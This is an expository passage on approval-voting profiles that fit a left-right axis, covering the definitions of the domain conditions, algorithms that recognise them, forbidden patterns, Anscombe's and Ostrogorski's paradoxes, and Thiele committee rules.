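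CI and VI offer no such guarantee. Ballots that each approve one candidate fit every axis, and a blank ballot together with {a} and {b} satisfies VI in every order of the three voters. Some profiles, such as the staircase profile, do determine their axis, but an analyst has to check each one. The same is true of PSC. The ballots {a}, {a,b} and {b,c} are PSC in any order that puts {b,c} at an end, so the order of the other two voters is not determined.

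In five of the conditions, voters and candidates have positions on the line, and a rule based on distance determines every ballot.

| Condition | A voter approves a candidate when their distance is at most | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| DUE | r | Only the positions |
| CI | r, the voter's own radius | Positions and voters' tolerance |
| VI | s, the candidate's own radius | Positions and candidates' appeal |
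| VCI | r + s | Both tolerance and appeal |
| LC | r − s | Both, but the candidate's width now counts against her |

DUE supports the strongest reading, in which a single scale applies to everyone and a voter is closer to each candidate she approves than to any she rejects. Many different positions on the scale explain the same ballots, but some arrangements of the candidates are impossible. The failing example shows that sometimes no positions fit the ballots, even when suitable orders exist.

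CI supports the weaker claim that the candidates have a common order and each voter approves a range of it. This is what people usually mean when they call an electorate left-right, and it is enough for most results that assume a line. But the distances between candidates are arbitrary, so we cannot infer from CI ballots that two neighbouring candidates are close together or that a voter who approves many candidates is a moderate.

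Under VI, the voters are placed in a common order, and the candidates differ in how widely they appeal. In the profile {a,b}, {a,c}, {a,d}, all three voters approve a, and only one voter approves each of the other candidates. No order of the candidates makes every ballot an interval, but any order of the voters satisfies VI.

VCI and LC still place every voter and candidate on the line, but nearness alone no longer determines approval. Under VCI, a voter may reject a nearby candidate and approve a more distant one with broader appeal. Under LC, she may even reject a candidate whose midpoint is at her own position, because the candidate's interval is wider than hers. Anyone who says that a profile "embeds on a line" because it satisfies LC should therefore add that the objects on the line are intervals.

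PSC orders the voters but gives the candidates no positions, so it does not justify saying that the candidates fit on a line. In the triangle profile, even the voters' order is arbitrary, because every order satisfies PSC.

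## Testing whether a profile fits

With ten candidates there are 1,814,400 possible axes, counting each order and its mirror image as one, and with twenty there are more than 10^18. Checking one axis takes only a quick look along each row, but there are too many axes to check them all. A practical test uses each ballot to rule out many orders at once.

### Candidate interval and the PQ-tree

Testing for CI is the same as solving the *consecutive-ones problem*, which is to decide whether we can reorder the columns of a 0/1 matrix so that the 1s in each row are adjacent. Kellogg Booth and George Lueker solved it in 1976 with a method that runs in time proportional to the size of the matrix.

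Their method goes through the rows one at a time and stores all the orders that still fit in a *PQ-tree*. The leaves of the tree are the candidates, and each branching point is either a P-node, whose branches may stand in any order, or a Q-node, whose branches have a fixed order that can only be reversed. If we write P-nodes with round brackets and Q-nodes with square brackets, (a b c) means all six orders of three candidates, while [a b c] means only a b c and c b a.

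Suppose there are five candidates and the ballots are {a,b,c}, {c,d,e}, {b,c} and {b,c,d}.

| Ballot added | Tree | Orders left |
|---|---|---|
| None | (a b c d e) | 120 |
| {a,b,c} | ((a b c) d e) | 36 |
| {c,d,e} | [(a b) c (d e)] | 8 |
| {b,c} | [a b c (d e)] | 4 |
| {b,c,d} | [a b c d e] | 2 |

The ballot {a,b,c} makes the tree group those three candidates into one block that can go anywhere among d and e. The ballot {c,d,e} overlaps with it only in c, so c must stand in the middle, with a and b on one side and d and e on the other. These three parts can no longer be reordered freely, so the tree represents them with a Q-node. The ballot {b,c} then puts b next to c, and {b,c,d} puts d next to c on the other side, which leaves only the axis a, b, c, d, e and its mirror image.

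If a fifth voter approves {a,e}, neither remaining order puts a next to e, so the profile fails CI. Processing the ballots in a different order would give the same result.

The final tree also shows how much the ballots reveal about the axis, because it represents every order that fits.

### Reusing the same test

Elkind and Lackner showed that the consecutive-ones test can also be used to check for VI, CEI and VEI. To check for VI, we transpose the matrix so that the voters become the columns.

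For CEI, we add a second row for each voter, with her 0s and 1s exchanged. This works because her approved candidates sit together at one end of the axis exactly when her approved and rejected candidates each form a block. For example, the ballots {a,b}, {b} and {b,c} satisfy CI with the axis a b c. Exchanging {b} gives {a,c}, which forms the triangle profile with {a,b} and {b,c}, so CEI fails. For VEI, we transpose the matrix and then add the exchanged rows. With n voters and m candidates, each of the four tests takes time proportional to nm.

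Programs for the consecutive-ones problem are complicated. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, report that most available programs fail on some edge cases. The same paper gives a much simpler test for CEI and VEI that is just as fast.

The test for CEI defines the distance between two candidates as the number of voters who approve exactly one of them. It starts with any candidate, finds the candidate furthest from that one, and sorts all the candidates by their distance from this second candidate. If the profile satisfies CEI, the resulting order is a suitable axis, so the test only has to check whether every ballot meets the condition on that order.

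Along a CEI axis, each row switches between 0 and 1 at most once. The distance between two candidates is therefore the number of switches between them, and these distances add up along the axis. The candidate furthest from any starting candidate must be at an end of the axis or have exactly the same supporters as one who is.

In the profile {a,b}, {a}, {c}, {b,c}, the distance is 2 between a and b, 2 between b and c, and 4 between a and c. Sorting the candidates by distance from a gives a, b, c, which is a CEI axis. Sorting by distance from b leaves a and c tied. The same procedure on voters instead of candidates tests for VEI. Baharav and colleagues also adapted it to single-crossing rankings, where it is faster than earlier tests.

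### A shared radius, and candidates with a width

A profile with a CI axis may still fail DUE, which requires one radius for all voters. Elkind and Lackner credit Nederlof and Woeginger (2015) with a polynomial-time test that uses the link between DUE and bipartite permutation graphs. Such a graph has a strong ordering of voters and candidates. If we arrange the matrix in this order and leave out blank ballots, the first and last approved candidates never move left from one voter to the next.

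The staircase profile has this shape. The ballots {a,b,c}, {b,c,d}, {b} and {c} do not. They fit only the axes a b c d and a c b d, up to reversal. On the first axis, {b} lies strictly inside {a,b,c}, and on the second, {c} does.

A practical test for VCI, where voters and candidates each have an interval and a voter approves the candidates whose intervals overlap their own, took longer to develop. A polynomial-time algorithm has existed since 1997, but its time bound grows with the sixth power of the number of approvals. Rafiey (2012), in *Recognizing Interval Bigraphs by Forbidden Patterns*, reduced the bound to the total number of voters and candidates multiplied by the number of approvals. With 100 voters, 10 candidates and 300 approvals, the old bound is around 10^20 steps and the new one is 33,000, ignoring constant factors.

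Rafiey's algorithm looks for a single order of all the voters and candidates together. Whenever x, y and z appear in that sequence, with x and y both voters or both candidates and z of the other type, an approval between x and z must be accompanied by one between y and z. Sorting the intervals by their right ends produces such an order. If x and z overlap, z's interval starts before x's ends and finishes after y's ends, so it contains y's right end and overlaps y's interval.

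The algorithm works with statements of the form "x comes before y", some of which force others. For example, if voter x approves z and voter y does not, placing x before y forces z before y, because the sequence x, y, z would break the rule. The algorithm groups the statements that force one another. For each group, it chooses either the original statements or their reverses, works out the consequences, and looks for cycles such as x before y, y before z and z before x. It uses any cycles it finds to identify which groups to reverse. If cycles remain after the reversals, the profile is not VCI.

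A profile is LC exactly when every voter and candidate can be given an arc on a circle so that any two voters' arcs meet, any two candidates' arcs meet, and a voter's arc meets a candidate's exactly when she rejects the candidate. According to *Graph classes equivalent to 12-representable graphs* (2022), an algorithm can find such arcs, or establish that there are none, in time proportional to the square of the total number of voters and candidates. Rafiey cites a linear-time method, but *Interval-Like Graphs and Digraphs* (2018) reports that none faster than quadratic was known.

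| Condition | What the test looks for | Time, for n voters and m candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | Ballots that are identical or disjoint | Polynomial |
| CEI, VEI | A sorted order that passes a check | nm |
| CI, VI | Consecutive ones | nm |
| Weakly single-crossing | An order of at most three preferences | Polynomial |
| DUE | A strong ordering | nm |
| VCI | One order of voters and candidates | (n + m) × number of approvals |
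| LC | Arcs on a circle | (n + m)² |
| PSC | An order of the voters | Polynomial |

The time for DUE comes from *Recognition and Drawing of Stick Graphs* (2018).

Profiles can be tested quickly on a line, but testing is far harder when voters and candidates are points in a plane and each voter approves every candidate inside a circle around her. *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* (2016) proves that, in two or more dimensions, testing is as hard as deciding whether any given system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This is true whether the voters share a radius or have their own.

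### Proving that no order exists

When a test finds an axis, anyone can confirm it by checking the rows. When a program reports that no axis exists, a short proof is useful, especially since programs can be wrong.

If we ignore b and d, the ballots {a,b,c}, {c,d,e} and {a,e} from the PQ-tree example become {a,c}, {c,e} and {a,e}. This is the triangle profile, which fits no axis, so no axis can fit the full ballots either.

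In 1972 Alan Tucker listed all the minimal patterns of this kind, which comprise three infinite families and two single patterns. A profile satisfies CI exactly when it contains none of them. One family consists of rings, such as {a,b}, {b,c}, {c,d}, {d,a}, the smallest of which is the triangle. Another starts with {a,b}, {a,c}, {a,d}, where a would need three neighbours. One of the single patterns is 110000 / 001100 / 000011 / 010101. Its first three ballots pair up the six candidates, so each candidate must stand next to her partner. The fourth voter approves one candidate from each pair. These three would have to be consecutive, which leaves no room for the middle one's partner beside her.

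For CEI and VEI, the list is finite. Terzopoulou, Karpov and Obraztsova (2021), in *Restricted Domains of Dichotomous Preferences with Possibly Incomplete Information*, proved that five small patterns are enough. They state the theorem for VEI, and it covers CEI once voters and candidates change places. This is the CEI version of one of the patterns:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
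| Voter 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If both ballots started from the same end of the axis, one would contain the other, but voter 1 approves b without c and voter 2 approves c without b. If they started from opposite ends, they could overlap or there could be a candidate that neither includes, but not both. Here both include a and neither includes d.

The other four patterns each have three voters and three candidates, and they all fail for the same reason. Each voter either approves exactly one candidate or rejects exactly one, and this candidate is different for each voter. Each of these candidates must be at one end of the three, but there are only two ends. The patterns differ in how many voters, from none to all three, reject one candidate rather than approve one.

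We can also use a fast test to locate such a pattern. Baharav and colleagues describe the method for a related condition on yes-or-no issues and note that it applies more widely. For CEI, we split the voters into four groups. A pattern involves at most three voters, so we can delete at least one group and still have a profile that fails. We rerun the test to find that group, delete it, and repeat with the remaining voters. Each round has about three quarters as many voters as the last, so the total time is still proportional to nm. We then do the same with the candidates, in five groups.

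The obstructions to LC are less compact. *Interval-Like Graphs and Digraphs* gives two kinds, the triangle profile and the *edge-asteroid*. An edge-asteroid is an odd number of approvals connected in a particular way. The simplest case has three approvals, and a chain of approvals connects any two of them while avoiding every candidate approved by the voter in the third approval and every voter who approves the candidate in it.

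The ballots {a,b,c}, {a,x}, {b,y} and {c,z} contain one, formed by the last three voters' approvals of x, y and z. Suppose the profile is LC. LC implies that if voter i approves p and rejects q, while voter j approves q and rejects p, then i comes before j exactly when p comes before q. The last three voters must therefore be in the same order as x, y and z. By symmetry, we can assume that the voter who approves {a,x} comes first among them, followed by the voter who approves {b,y} and then the voter who approves {c,z}.

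Comparing these two voters on a and y puts a before y. Comparing the {a,b,c} voter with the middle voter on a and y then puts the {a,b,c} voter before the middle voter, so comparing the same two on c and y puts c before y. Comparing the {c,z} voter with the middle voter on c and y then puts the {c,z} voter before the middle voter too. This is a contradiction, because the middle voter should be between the other two.

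No such description exists for VCI. Rafiey notes that there are infinitely many obstructions, which do not seem to fall into a few families.

### Possibly single-crossing ballots

Elkind and Lackner left open in 2015 whether a fast test for PSC exists. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer found one in 2023. They later learned that Beresnev and Davydov had proposed a solution in a 1979 Russian paper related to the problem of where to build plants. Russian-speaking experts believe the paper's argument is missing steps.

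The algorithm looks for an order of the voters. If voters 1 and 3 approve a but not b, and voter 2 approves b but not a, then voter 2 cannot be placed between voters 1 and 3. A profile is PSC exactly when some order satisfies every constraint of this kind. Finding an order that satisfies an arbitrary list of "not between" constraints is NP-hard, so a fast test must use some special property of the constraints that approval ballots produce.

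The constraint on voters 1, 2 and 3 means that 1 comes before 2 exactly when 3 comes before 2. The algorithm links such statements into groups that must be true or false together. If a group contains both "1 before 2" and "2 before 1", no order exists. Otherwise each group has an opposite in which every statement is reversed, and exactly one of the two must be true. The algorithm must then choose one group from each pair so that the chosen statements form no cycle. With g pairs there are 2^g combinations.

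Constantinescu and Wattenhofer proved that for approval ballots there is no need to try them all, because a suitable choice always exists if no group contains a cycle on its own. The proof shows that the only cycles left to consider involve three groups, which consist of all the pairs between A and B, between B and C, and between C and A, where A, B and C are separate sets of voters.

To avoid a cycle, we number the voters in any order and always place the set with the lowest-numbered voter first. A cycle would then require the lowest number in A to be below the lowest in B, the lowest in B to be below the lowest in C, and the lowest in C to be below the lowest in A, which is impossible. The proof relies on a computer program for the case analysis in one lemma.

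They also showed that no finite list of patterns characterises PSC. Rings of four or more voters violate it. In the ring {a,b}, {b,c}, {c,d}, {d,a}, voter 1 cannot be placed between voters 2 and 3, because they both approve c and reject a while she does the opposite. She also cannot be placed between voters 3 and 4, because they both approve d and reject b while she does the opposite. The other three voters must therefore all be on one side of her, which puts her at an end. The same argument puts each of the four voters at an end, which is impossible because there are only two ends.

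Removing any voter or candidate from a ring leaves only chains, which satisfy even DUE. Every condition in the table from DUE to PSC excludes these rings and allows the chains, so none of these conditions can be characterised by a finite list of forbidden patterns. By contrast, two small forbidden patterns characterise single-crossing rankings.

The fast test is known to work only for ballots with two grades. When voters can give any number of grades, testing is NP-hard. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer left the three-grade case open. One of their lemmas does not hold for three grades, but they found no profile on which the algorithm fails.

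### Ballots with missing entries

A voter may not have considered every candidate, which leaves blanks in the matrix. Terzopoulou and colleagues study whether we can fill the blanks so that a condition holds, and whether it holds however we fill them.

Deciding whether blanks can be filled so that a profile satisfies VI is NP-complete, as Klinz, Rudolf and Woeginger showed in 1995. Exchanging voters and candidates gives the same result for CI. Golumbic gave a fast method for partition profiles in 1998. Terzopoulou and colleagues give one for a stricter version of VEI in which every block must start from the same end. For the candidate version of this condition, we draw an arrow from x to y whenever some voter approves x and rejects y. If the arrows contain no cycle, we can use any candidate order that follows them and fill in approvals on each ballot up to its last known approval.

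They also present a polynomial-time algorithm for filling blanks to satisfy VEI itself. In the candidate version, two ballots must start from the same end of the axis if both approve x and reject y, and from opposite ends if one approves x and rejects y while the other does the reverse. After sorting the ballots this way, the algorithm swaps the 0s and 1s in those that start from the far end and applies the test for blocks that all start from the same end.

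This algorithm is wrong, as a small example shows.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0 | ? |
| Voter 2 | ? | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | ? | 1 |

No two voters have judged the same two candidates, so the algorithm exchanges no ballots. It then finds the cycle a to b, b to c, c to a and reports failure. But the blanks can be filled to give the ballots {a}, {a,b} and {c}, which satisfy CEI on the axis a b c.

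There is probably no simple repair, because testing for CEI with blanks is NP-hard. To show this, we start with any list of "not between" constraints and treat the items to be ordered as candidates. For each constraint that y must not stand between x and z, we add a voter who approves x and z, rejects y and leaves the rest blank. We can fill in her blanks so that her approved candidates form a block at one end of the axis exactly when y is not between x and z. A fast method for CEI with blanks would therefore solve the NP-hard ordering problem behind PSC. Exchanging voters and candidates gives the same conclusion for VEI.

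Terzopoulou and colleagues' result on whether VEI holds however we fill the blanks is unaffected. The list of forbidden patterns for VEI is finite, so a program can check every small part of the matrix for blanks that could be filled to produce one. The list for VI is infinite, so this method does not apply, and they left the question open.

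## Choosing one winner or answering yes-or-no questions

An axis supports some results about single winners and about sets of yes-or-no questions, but counting approvals and avoiding majority cycles don't require one.

### Why approval ballots have no majority cycles

Suppose we compare candidates a and b by majority. Voters who approve both or neither take no side, so a's lead over b is the number of voters who approve only a minus the number who approve only b. If we add the voters who approve both to each number, the difference stays the same, but the numbers become the two candidates' total approvals:

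lead of a over b = approvals of a − approvals of b

When voters only divide candidates into approved and unapproved, a majority prefers a to b exactly when a has more approvals. Majority cycles are impossible because they would require a to have more approvals than b, b more than c, and c more than a. The candidate with the most approvals never loses a majority comparison. Ken-ichi Inada showed in 1964 that these dichotomous preferences rule out majority cycles, and Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn used the idea in their 1978 analysis of approval voting.

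For example, the triangle profile fits no axis, but it has no cycle because each candidate has two approvals and every comparison is a tie.

The argument depends on voters being indifferent among the candidates they approve, so it may not hold when their ballots are shortened versions of longer rankings.

| Voters | Ranking | Ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Two | a, b, c | {a,b} |
| One | c, b, a | {b,c} |

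Candidate b wins with three approvals, against two for a and one for c, even though two of the three voters prefer a to b. Those two approve both candidates, so their ballots count as indifferent between them. The third voter approves b but not a, which gives b a one-vote lead over a.

This can happen even when the ballots fit an axis. Here they fit the axis a b c, and the rankings are single-peaked on it. Under Black's theorem for rankings, the winner is a, the middle voter's favourite. Whether b is a bad choice is debatable, since b is the only candidate all three voters accept. If the first two voters had approved only a, then a would have won, so the result depends on where voters stop approving as well as how they rank the candidates.

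The rankings behind the ballots can still form a cycle, as they do for Condorcet's three voters. If each of them approves their top two candidates, their ballots are {a,b}, {b,c} and {a,c}. This is the triangle profile again, with a three-way tie.

### The median voter's ballot

Under VEI, voters can be ordered so that each candidate's supporters form a block at one end of the order. This gives a counterpart of Black's theorem for approval ballots. If the number of voters is odd, a candidate has majority approval exactly when the median voter in that order approves them.

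If a majority approves a candidate, her supporters fill more than half the row without a break, so they include the median voter. Conversely, if the median voter approves a candidate, that candidate's supporters stretch from the middle to one end of the row, so they are a majority.

For example, the ballots {a,b}, {a,d} and {c,d} satisfy VEI in that order. Candidates a and d each have two approvals out of three, and {a,d} is the median voter's ballot.

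Under VI, only the first half of the proof works. Any unbroken block of more than half the voters includes the median voter, so she approves every candidate whom a majority approves. But she may also approve others, because a block that includes her can be short. If the median voter in the example also approves e, whom nobody else approves, VI still holds and her ballot becomes {a,d,e}, but only a and d have majority approval.

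With an even number of voters, there are two median voters. Under VI, both of them approve every candidate who has more than half the votes. Under VEI, the converse also holds, so every candidate they both approve has more than half the votes.

These results are about majorities, but a candidate can win an approval election without one. Under VEI, the median voter approves the winner unless the median ballot is blank, because any candidate on that ballot has a majority. Under VI, the median voter may not approve the winner. For example, if the ballots are, in order, {a}, {a}, {c}, {b} and {b}, then a and b tie for first place and the median voter approves only c.

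List proved the VEI result, with propositions as the columns, as a way to avoid the courtroom contradiction. In his example, five people judge a defendant. They are arranged here in a suitable order.

| | He did it | He had a duty not to | He is liable | He is liable exactly when the first two are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person 3 | No | No | No | Yes |
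| Person 4 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Person 5 | Yes | No | No | Yes |

In each column, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The majority's answers are no, no, no and yes, the same as person 3's. Person 3's answers are consistent, so the majority's are too.

List also proved that, on such profiles, majority voting on each proposition is the only procedure that treats all people alike, treats all propositions alike and always gives consistent answers, leaving a question open only when the votes are tied. For example, adopting the views of the second person from the left would not treat the propositions alike, because it would accept the duty and reject the claim that he did it, although two people support each.

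Dietrich and List added the VI version and a similar result for CI. Under CI, some voter approves every candidate whom a majority approves. Any two majorities have a voter in common, so someone approves both the leftmost and the rightmost of these candidates, and since her ballot has no gaps, she approves everyone between them. In the triangle profile, a majority approves each of the three candidates, but no voter approves all three.

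Dietrich and List also showed that CI, VI and VEI become equivalent when the columns include each proposition and its negation and everyone accepts exactly one of the two. This equivalence does not carry over to ordinary approval ballots, because leaving a candidate unmarked does not mean approving an opposite candidate.

*Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) uses List's result to define a vague statement as true when it holds on a majority of perspectives. With one vague word, such as "tall", perspectives might differ only in where they draw the line, which would put them in the order that result requires. But the work calls this condition "very demanding" and sees no reason to expect it to hold with several vague words.

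### When ballots overlap

If a profile satisfies CI and every two ballots share a candidate, then some candidate is on every ballot. This is the one-dimensional case of Helly's theorem, a result about overlapping convex sets.

For the proof, take the leftmost candidate on each ballot, let x be the one furthest to the right, and let Ann be a voter whose ballot starts at x. Every other ballot starts at x or to its left and overlaps Ann's, so it must include x. Everyone therefore approves x. The triangle profile shows that the axis is needed, because every two of its ballots overlap but no candidate is on all three.

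Requiring every two voters to agree on a candidate is a strong condition, and Berg, Norine and colleagues (2008) prove a more general theorem with a weaker one in *Voting in agreeable societies*. Suppose a profile satisfies CI and has at least m voters, and that among any m voters there are k, with k at least 2, who all approve the same candidate. Then at least a fraction (k−1)/(m−1) of all voters approve some candidate in common.

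For instance, if every group of three voters includes two who approve a common candidate, then some candidate is approved by at least half of the voters. To show this, let x be the same candidate as before, let y be the leftmost of all the candidates at the right end of a ballot, and let Bob be a voter whose ballot ends at y. If x is at y or to its left, everyone approves x. Otherwise, Ann's ballot starts after Bob's ends, so they have no candidate in common, and any third voter must agree with one of them. If she agrees with Ann, her ballot starts no later than x and reaches x, so she approves x. Likewise, if she agrees with Bob, she approves y. So every voter approves x or y, and at least half of the voters approve one of these two candidates.

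Berg and colleagues illustrate this with a street of 14 restaurants, A to N, where each resident eats only at the five nearest to home. Any three residents make 15 choices among 14 restaurants, so at least two of them share a restaurant, and some restaurant must attract at least half the town. Here E or J must do so, because any five neighbouring restaurants include at least one of them.

To prove the result for general k and m, we divide the voters into s groups so that no two voters in the same group approve the same candidate. Here s is the number of approvals of the most popular candidate. We place the voters one at a time, in order of where their ballots start. Voters with blank ballots can go in any group. Anyone already placed who shares a candidate with the next voter must approve the first candidate on that voter's ballot. At most s−1 people already placed approve that candidate,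 so at least one group contains none of them.

No k voters from the k−1 largest groups can all approve the same candidate, because two of them would be in the same group. These groups therefore contain at most m−1 voters in total, or (m−1)/(k−1) on average. The other groups are no larger, so the total number of voters n is at most s(m−1)/(k−1), and s is at least n(k−1)/(m−1).

When there are two equally large parties whose supporters approve only their own candidate, two of any three voters agree and no candidate is approved by more than half the voters, so the bound of one half is the best possible. The general bound is not always the best possible. If three of every four voters agree on a candidate, it guarantees two thirds, but Berg and colleagues prove that some candidate is approved by all but at most one voter. *Approval Voting in Product Societies* (2017) states that some profile attains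 the fraction (k−1)/(m−1) for any k and m, but with at least m voters, this is true only when m−1 is a multiple of k−1.

The guarantees weaken when the ballots are not single intervals on a line.

| Shape of ballots | Agreement in small groups | Support for the most popular position |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals on a line | Every two overlap | Everyone |
| Arcs on a circle | Every two overlap | More than half |
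| Two intervals on a line | Every two overlap | Can be below 0.39 |
| Intervals on a line | Two of every three overlap | At least half |
| Rectangles in a plane | Two of every three overlap | At least a quarter |

The row for two intervals comes from *Double-Interval Societies* (Klawe and colleagues, 2013), on voters who like two separate parts of the spectrum. The bound for rectangles comes from *On (2,3)-agreeable Box Societies* (2009), where each voter accepts a range on each of two issues. That bound may not be the best possible, since the least agreement in an example Berg and colleagues report is three eighths. The result in the plane is also about positions rather than candidates, so there may be no candidate at the popular position.

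These theorems have limited use for counting votes, because anyone who has the ballots can add up the approvals. They are more useful when the rule behind the ballots is known in advance, as it is with the restaurants. Berg and colleagues note that the only way to measure k and m for real issues is to survey large numbers of people. Three blank ballots are also enough to violate the assumption that among any three voters, at least two agree.

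### Packages of yes-or-no answers

In a referendum with several questions, each column of the matrix is an issue, and a 0 means the voter answered no. Taking the majority's answer to each question can produce an unpopular package of answers, as an example from Baharav and colleagues shows.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
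| Voter 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the five voters say yes to each issue, so the majority package is yes to everything. But voters 1, 2 and 3 disagree with it on two of the three issues. If voters prefer whichever package matches more of their answers, its exact opposite beats it 3 to 2. This is **Anscombe's paradox**, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976. **Ostrogorski's paradox** is more general and occurs whenever the majority package loses to at least one other package.

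When the majority package loses, no other package can be unbeaten. Any other package gives the minority's answer to at least one question, and a majority prefers the package that changes only that answer. (If some questions are tied, there can be several majority packages.) Checking whether the majority package is unbeaten is hard because a rival can differ from it in any combination of answers. Baharav and colleagues proved that the problem is co-NP-hard even when all questions are equally important, so a fast general method for it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP.

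The *single-switch* condition guarantees that the majority package is unbeaten. Ballots are single-switch if we can reword some of the issues as their opposites and then order the issues so that each voter says yes to a block touching one end of the order. This is CEI with rewording allowed. For example, the ballots 111010 / 101101 / 110010 are single-switch, because rewording the fifth issue and swapping the first two gives 111000 / 011111 / 110000.

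We only need to test one rewording for CEI, the one that reverses every issue the first voter supports, so that she says no to everything. This is enough because ballots of the required form keep that form when we move the first issue to the end and reverse its wording. For example, 1100 becomes 1000, and 0011 becomes 0111. By repeating this step, we can always reach an order in which the first voter says no to everything. In the five-voter example, the first three ballots after the blank one become {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, which form the triangle profile, so the condition fails.

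VEI implies the single-switch condition. If we reword the issues so that the first voter in the VEI order says no to everything, each issue's supporters form a block at the end of the order. Each voter then says yes to everything the previous voter did, and possibly more, so ordering the issues by their first supporter's position satisfies CEI. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's answers are therefore an unbeaten package.

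Gilbert Laffond and Jean Lainé showed in 2006 that single-switch ballots avoid Ostrogorski's paradox when all issues are equally important. Baharav and colleagues extended this to issues that differ in importance, as long as all voters weight them the same way. Their proof, in the full version of the paper, starts with Anscombe's paradox.

Suppose there are t issues, already worded and ordered as the condition requires. Each voter then either says yes to the first i issues and no to the rest, for some i from 1 to t, or gives exactly the opposite answers. We define three quantities:

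- x_i is the number of voters who say yes to exactly the first i issues, minus the number with the opposite answers.
- b_i is the number of yes votes on issue i minus the number of no votes.
- s_i is 1 if a voter who says yes to exactly the first i issues prefers the majority package to its opposite, −1 if she prefers the opposite, and 0 if she is indifferent. For i = 0, this voter says no to everything.

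The majority package's lead over its opposite is the sum of all the x_i s_i. Going from issue i to issue i+1 lowers b by 2x_i, and after the last issue b would reach −b_1. Since s_t is also equal to −s_0, we can rearrange the sum as follows:

lead = ½ × the sum of b_i (s_i − s_{i−1}), for i from 1 to t

No term in this sum is negative. The voters corresponding to s_{i−1} and s_i differ only on issue i, where the first says no and the second says yes. If the majority says yes, b_i is positive and the second voter likes the majority package at least as much as the first does, so s_i − s_{i−1} is not negative. If the majority says no, both signs reverse. If the issue is tied, the term is zero. So the majority package never loses to its opposite.

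One more step rules out Ostrogorski's paradox. When voters compare the majority package with any rival, the issues on which the two agree make no difference, so we can delete them. The ballots on the remaining issues are still single-switch, and the rival is the exact opposite of the majority package on those issues, so the rival cannot win.

The guarantee can fail when voters disagree about how important the issues are. Suppose four voters say yes to both of two issues and put 90 per cent of their weight on issue 1. Another five say no to issue 1 and yes to issue 2, and put 60 per cent of their weight on issue 1. These ballots are single-switch. If we count votes by weight, as Baharav and colleagues do in this setting, yes wins on issue 1 by 3.6 to 3.0. But the five voters oppose any package with a yes on issue 1, so any such package loses 5 to 4.

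The condition is also restrictive, since the probability that a random matrix satisfies it tends to zero as the numbers of voters and issues grow. Laffond and Lainé showed that it cannot be loosened much, because if a set of ballots is not single-switch, adding copies of some of the ballots or their opposites can produce Ostrogorski's paradox.

Anscombe's paradox also cannot occur if the majorities on the issues average at least three quarters of the voters. This generalises a rule that Carl Wagner published in 1983. The reason is simple when the issues are equally important. If the majority package loses to its opposite, fewer than half the voters agree with it on more than half the issues. Even if these voters agree with it on everything, the average agreement is below three quarters, because the other voters agree with it on at most half the issues. When all voters give the issues the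 same weights, a majority of three quarters on every issue also rules out Ostrogorski's paradox.

When Anscombe's paradox occurs and voters share the same weights, there is always a compromise package that agrees with the majority package on more than half of the total weight and does not lose to its opposite. In the five-voter example, one such package is yes to issues 1 and 2 and no to issue 3. It matches two of the majority's three answers, and every voter except voter 3 prefers it to its opposite.

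## Computing a winning committee

The column sums that decide a single approval winner also give the k candidates with the most approvals. Under many committee rules, however, the number of winners a voter already approves of affects how much another one adds. A candidate's value then depends on who else is on the committee, so we can't judge candidates one at a time.

### Thiele rules

The Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele proposed a family of such rules in 1895. Each *Thiele rule* has its own sequence of weights w_1, w_2, w_3 and so on, in which no weight is larger than the one before it. A voter adds w_1 to a committee's score for the first of its members she approves, w_2 for the second, and so on. If voter v approves j_v members of the committee W, then

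score(W) = the sum over all voters v of (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_{j_v})

and the rule elects a committee of size k with the highest score.

*Approval voting* has the weights 1, 1, 1, … and elects the candidates with the most approvals. The *Chamberlin-Courant* rule (Chamberlin and Courant 1983) has the weights 1, 0, 0, … and so counts the voters who approve at least one winner. *Proportional approval voting* (PAV) has the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … *Single-Peakedness and Total Unimodularity* (Peters 2016) notes that only these weights satisfy extended justified representation, a fairness condition for large like-minded groups.

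The rules differ in Lackner and Skowron's example with 100 voters and three seats, where 66 voters approve a, b and c, 33 approve only d, and one approves only e. Under PAV, {a,b,d} scores 99 + 33 = 132, because each of the 66 voters adds 1 + 1/2 and each of the 33 adds 1.

| Committee | Approval voting | Chamberlin-Courant | PAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a,b,c} | 198 | 66 | 121 |
| {a,b,d} | 165 | 99 | 132 |
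| {a,d,e} | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Approval voting elects {a,b,c}, PAV elects {a,b,d}, and Chamberlin-Courant elects {a,d,e} or one of the two committees that replace a with b or c.

For arbitrary ballots, finding a winning committee is NP-hard under every Thiele rule except approval voting. Lassota and Sornat (2026), in *Algorithms for Structured Elections under Thiele Voting Rules*, note that for Chamberlin-Courant and PAV this is true even when each voter approves exactly two candidates and each candidate has exactly three supporters. Such small ballots can be hard because they form a graph, with a dot for each candidate and a line for each voter joining the two candidates she approves. A committee that gives every voter an approved winner is a set of k dots that touches every line. Deciding whether such a set exists is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

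### Going through the voters in order

Elkind and Lackner looked for faster methods on CI and VI profiles. Their method for VI goes through the voters in VI order. At each voter, it considers every possible set of winners on that voter's ballot and every possible number of seats filled so far, and records the best score that the voters up to that point could have. Each candidate's supporters are consecutive, so once a candidate drops off the ballots, she never comes back, and the method only needs to count the seat she may have taken.

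If nobody approves more than s candidates, this method takes time proportional to 2^(2s) × k × n. The first factor is about 1,000 when s is 5, but about a trillion when s is 20. When the weights fall to zero after a fixed number of winners, as they do under Chamberlin-Courant, the method only has to track a few winners on each ballot, so it is fast for ballots of any length. There is a similar method for CI, and there are others for profiles where no candidate has many supporters.

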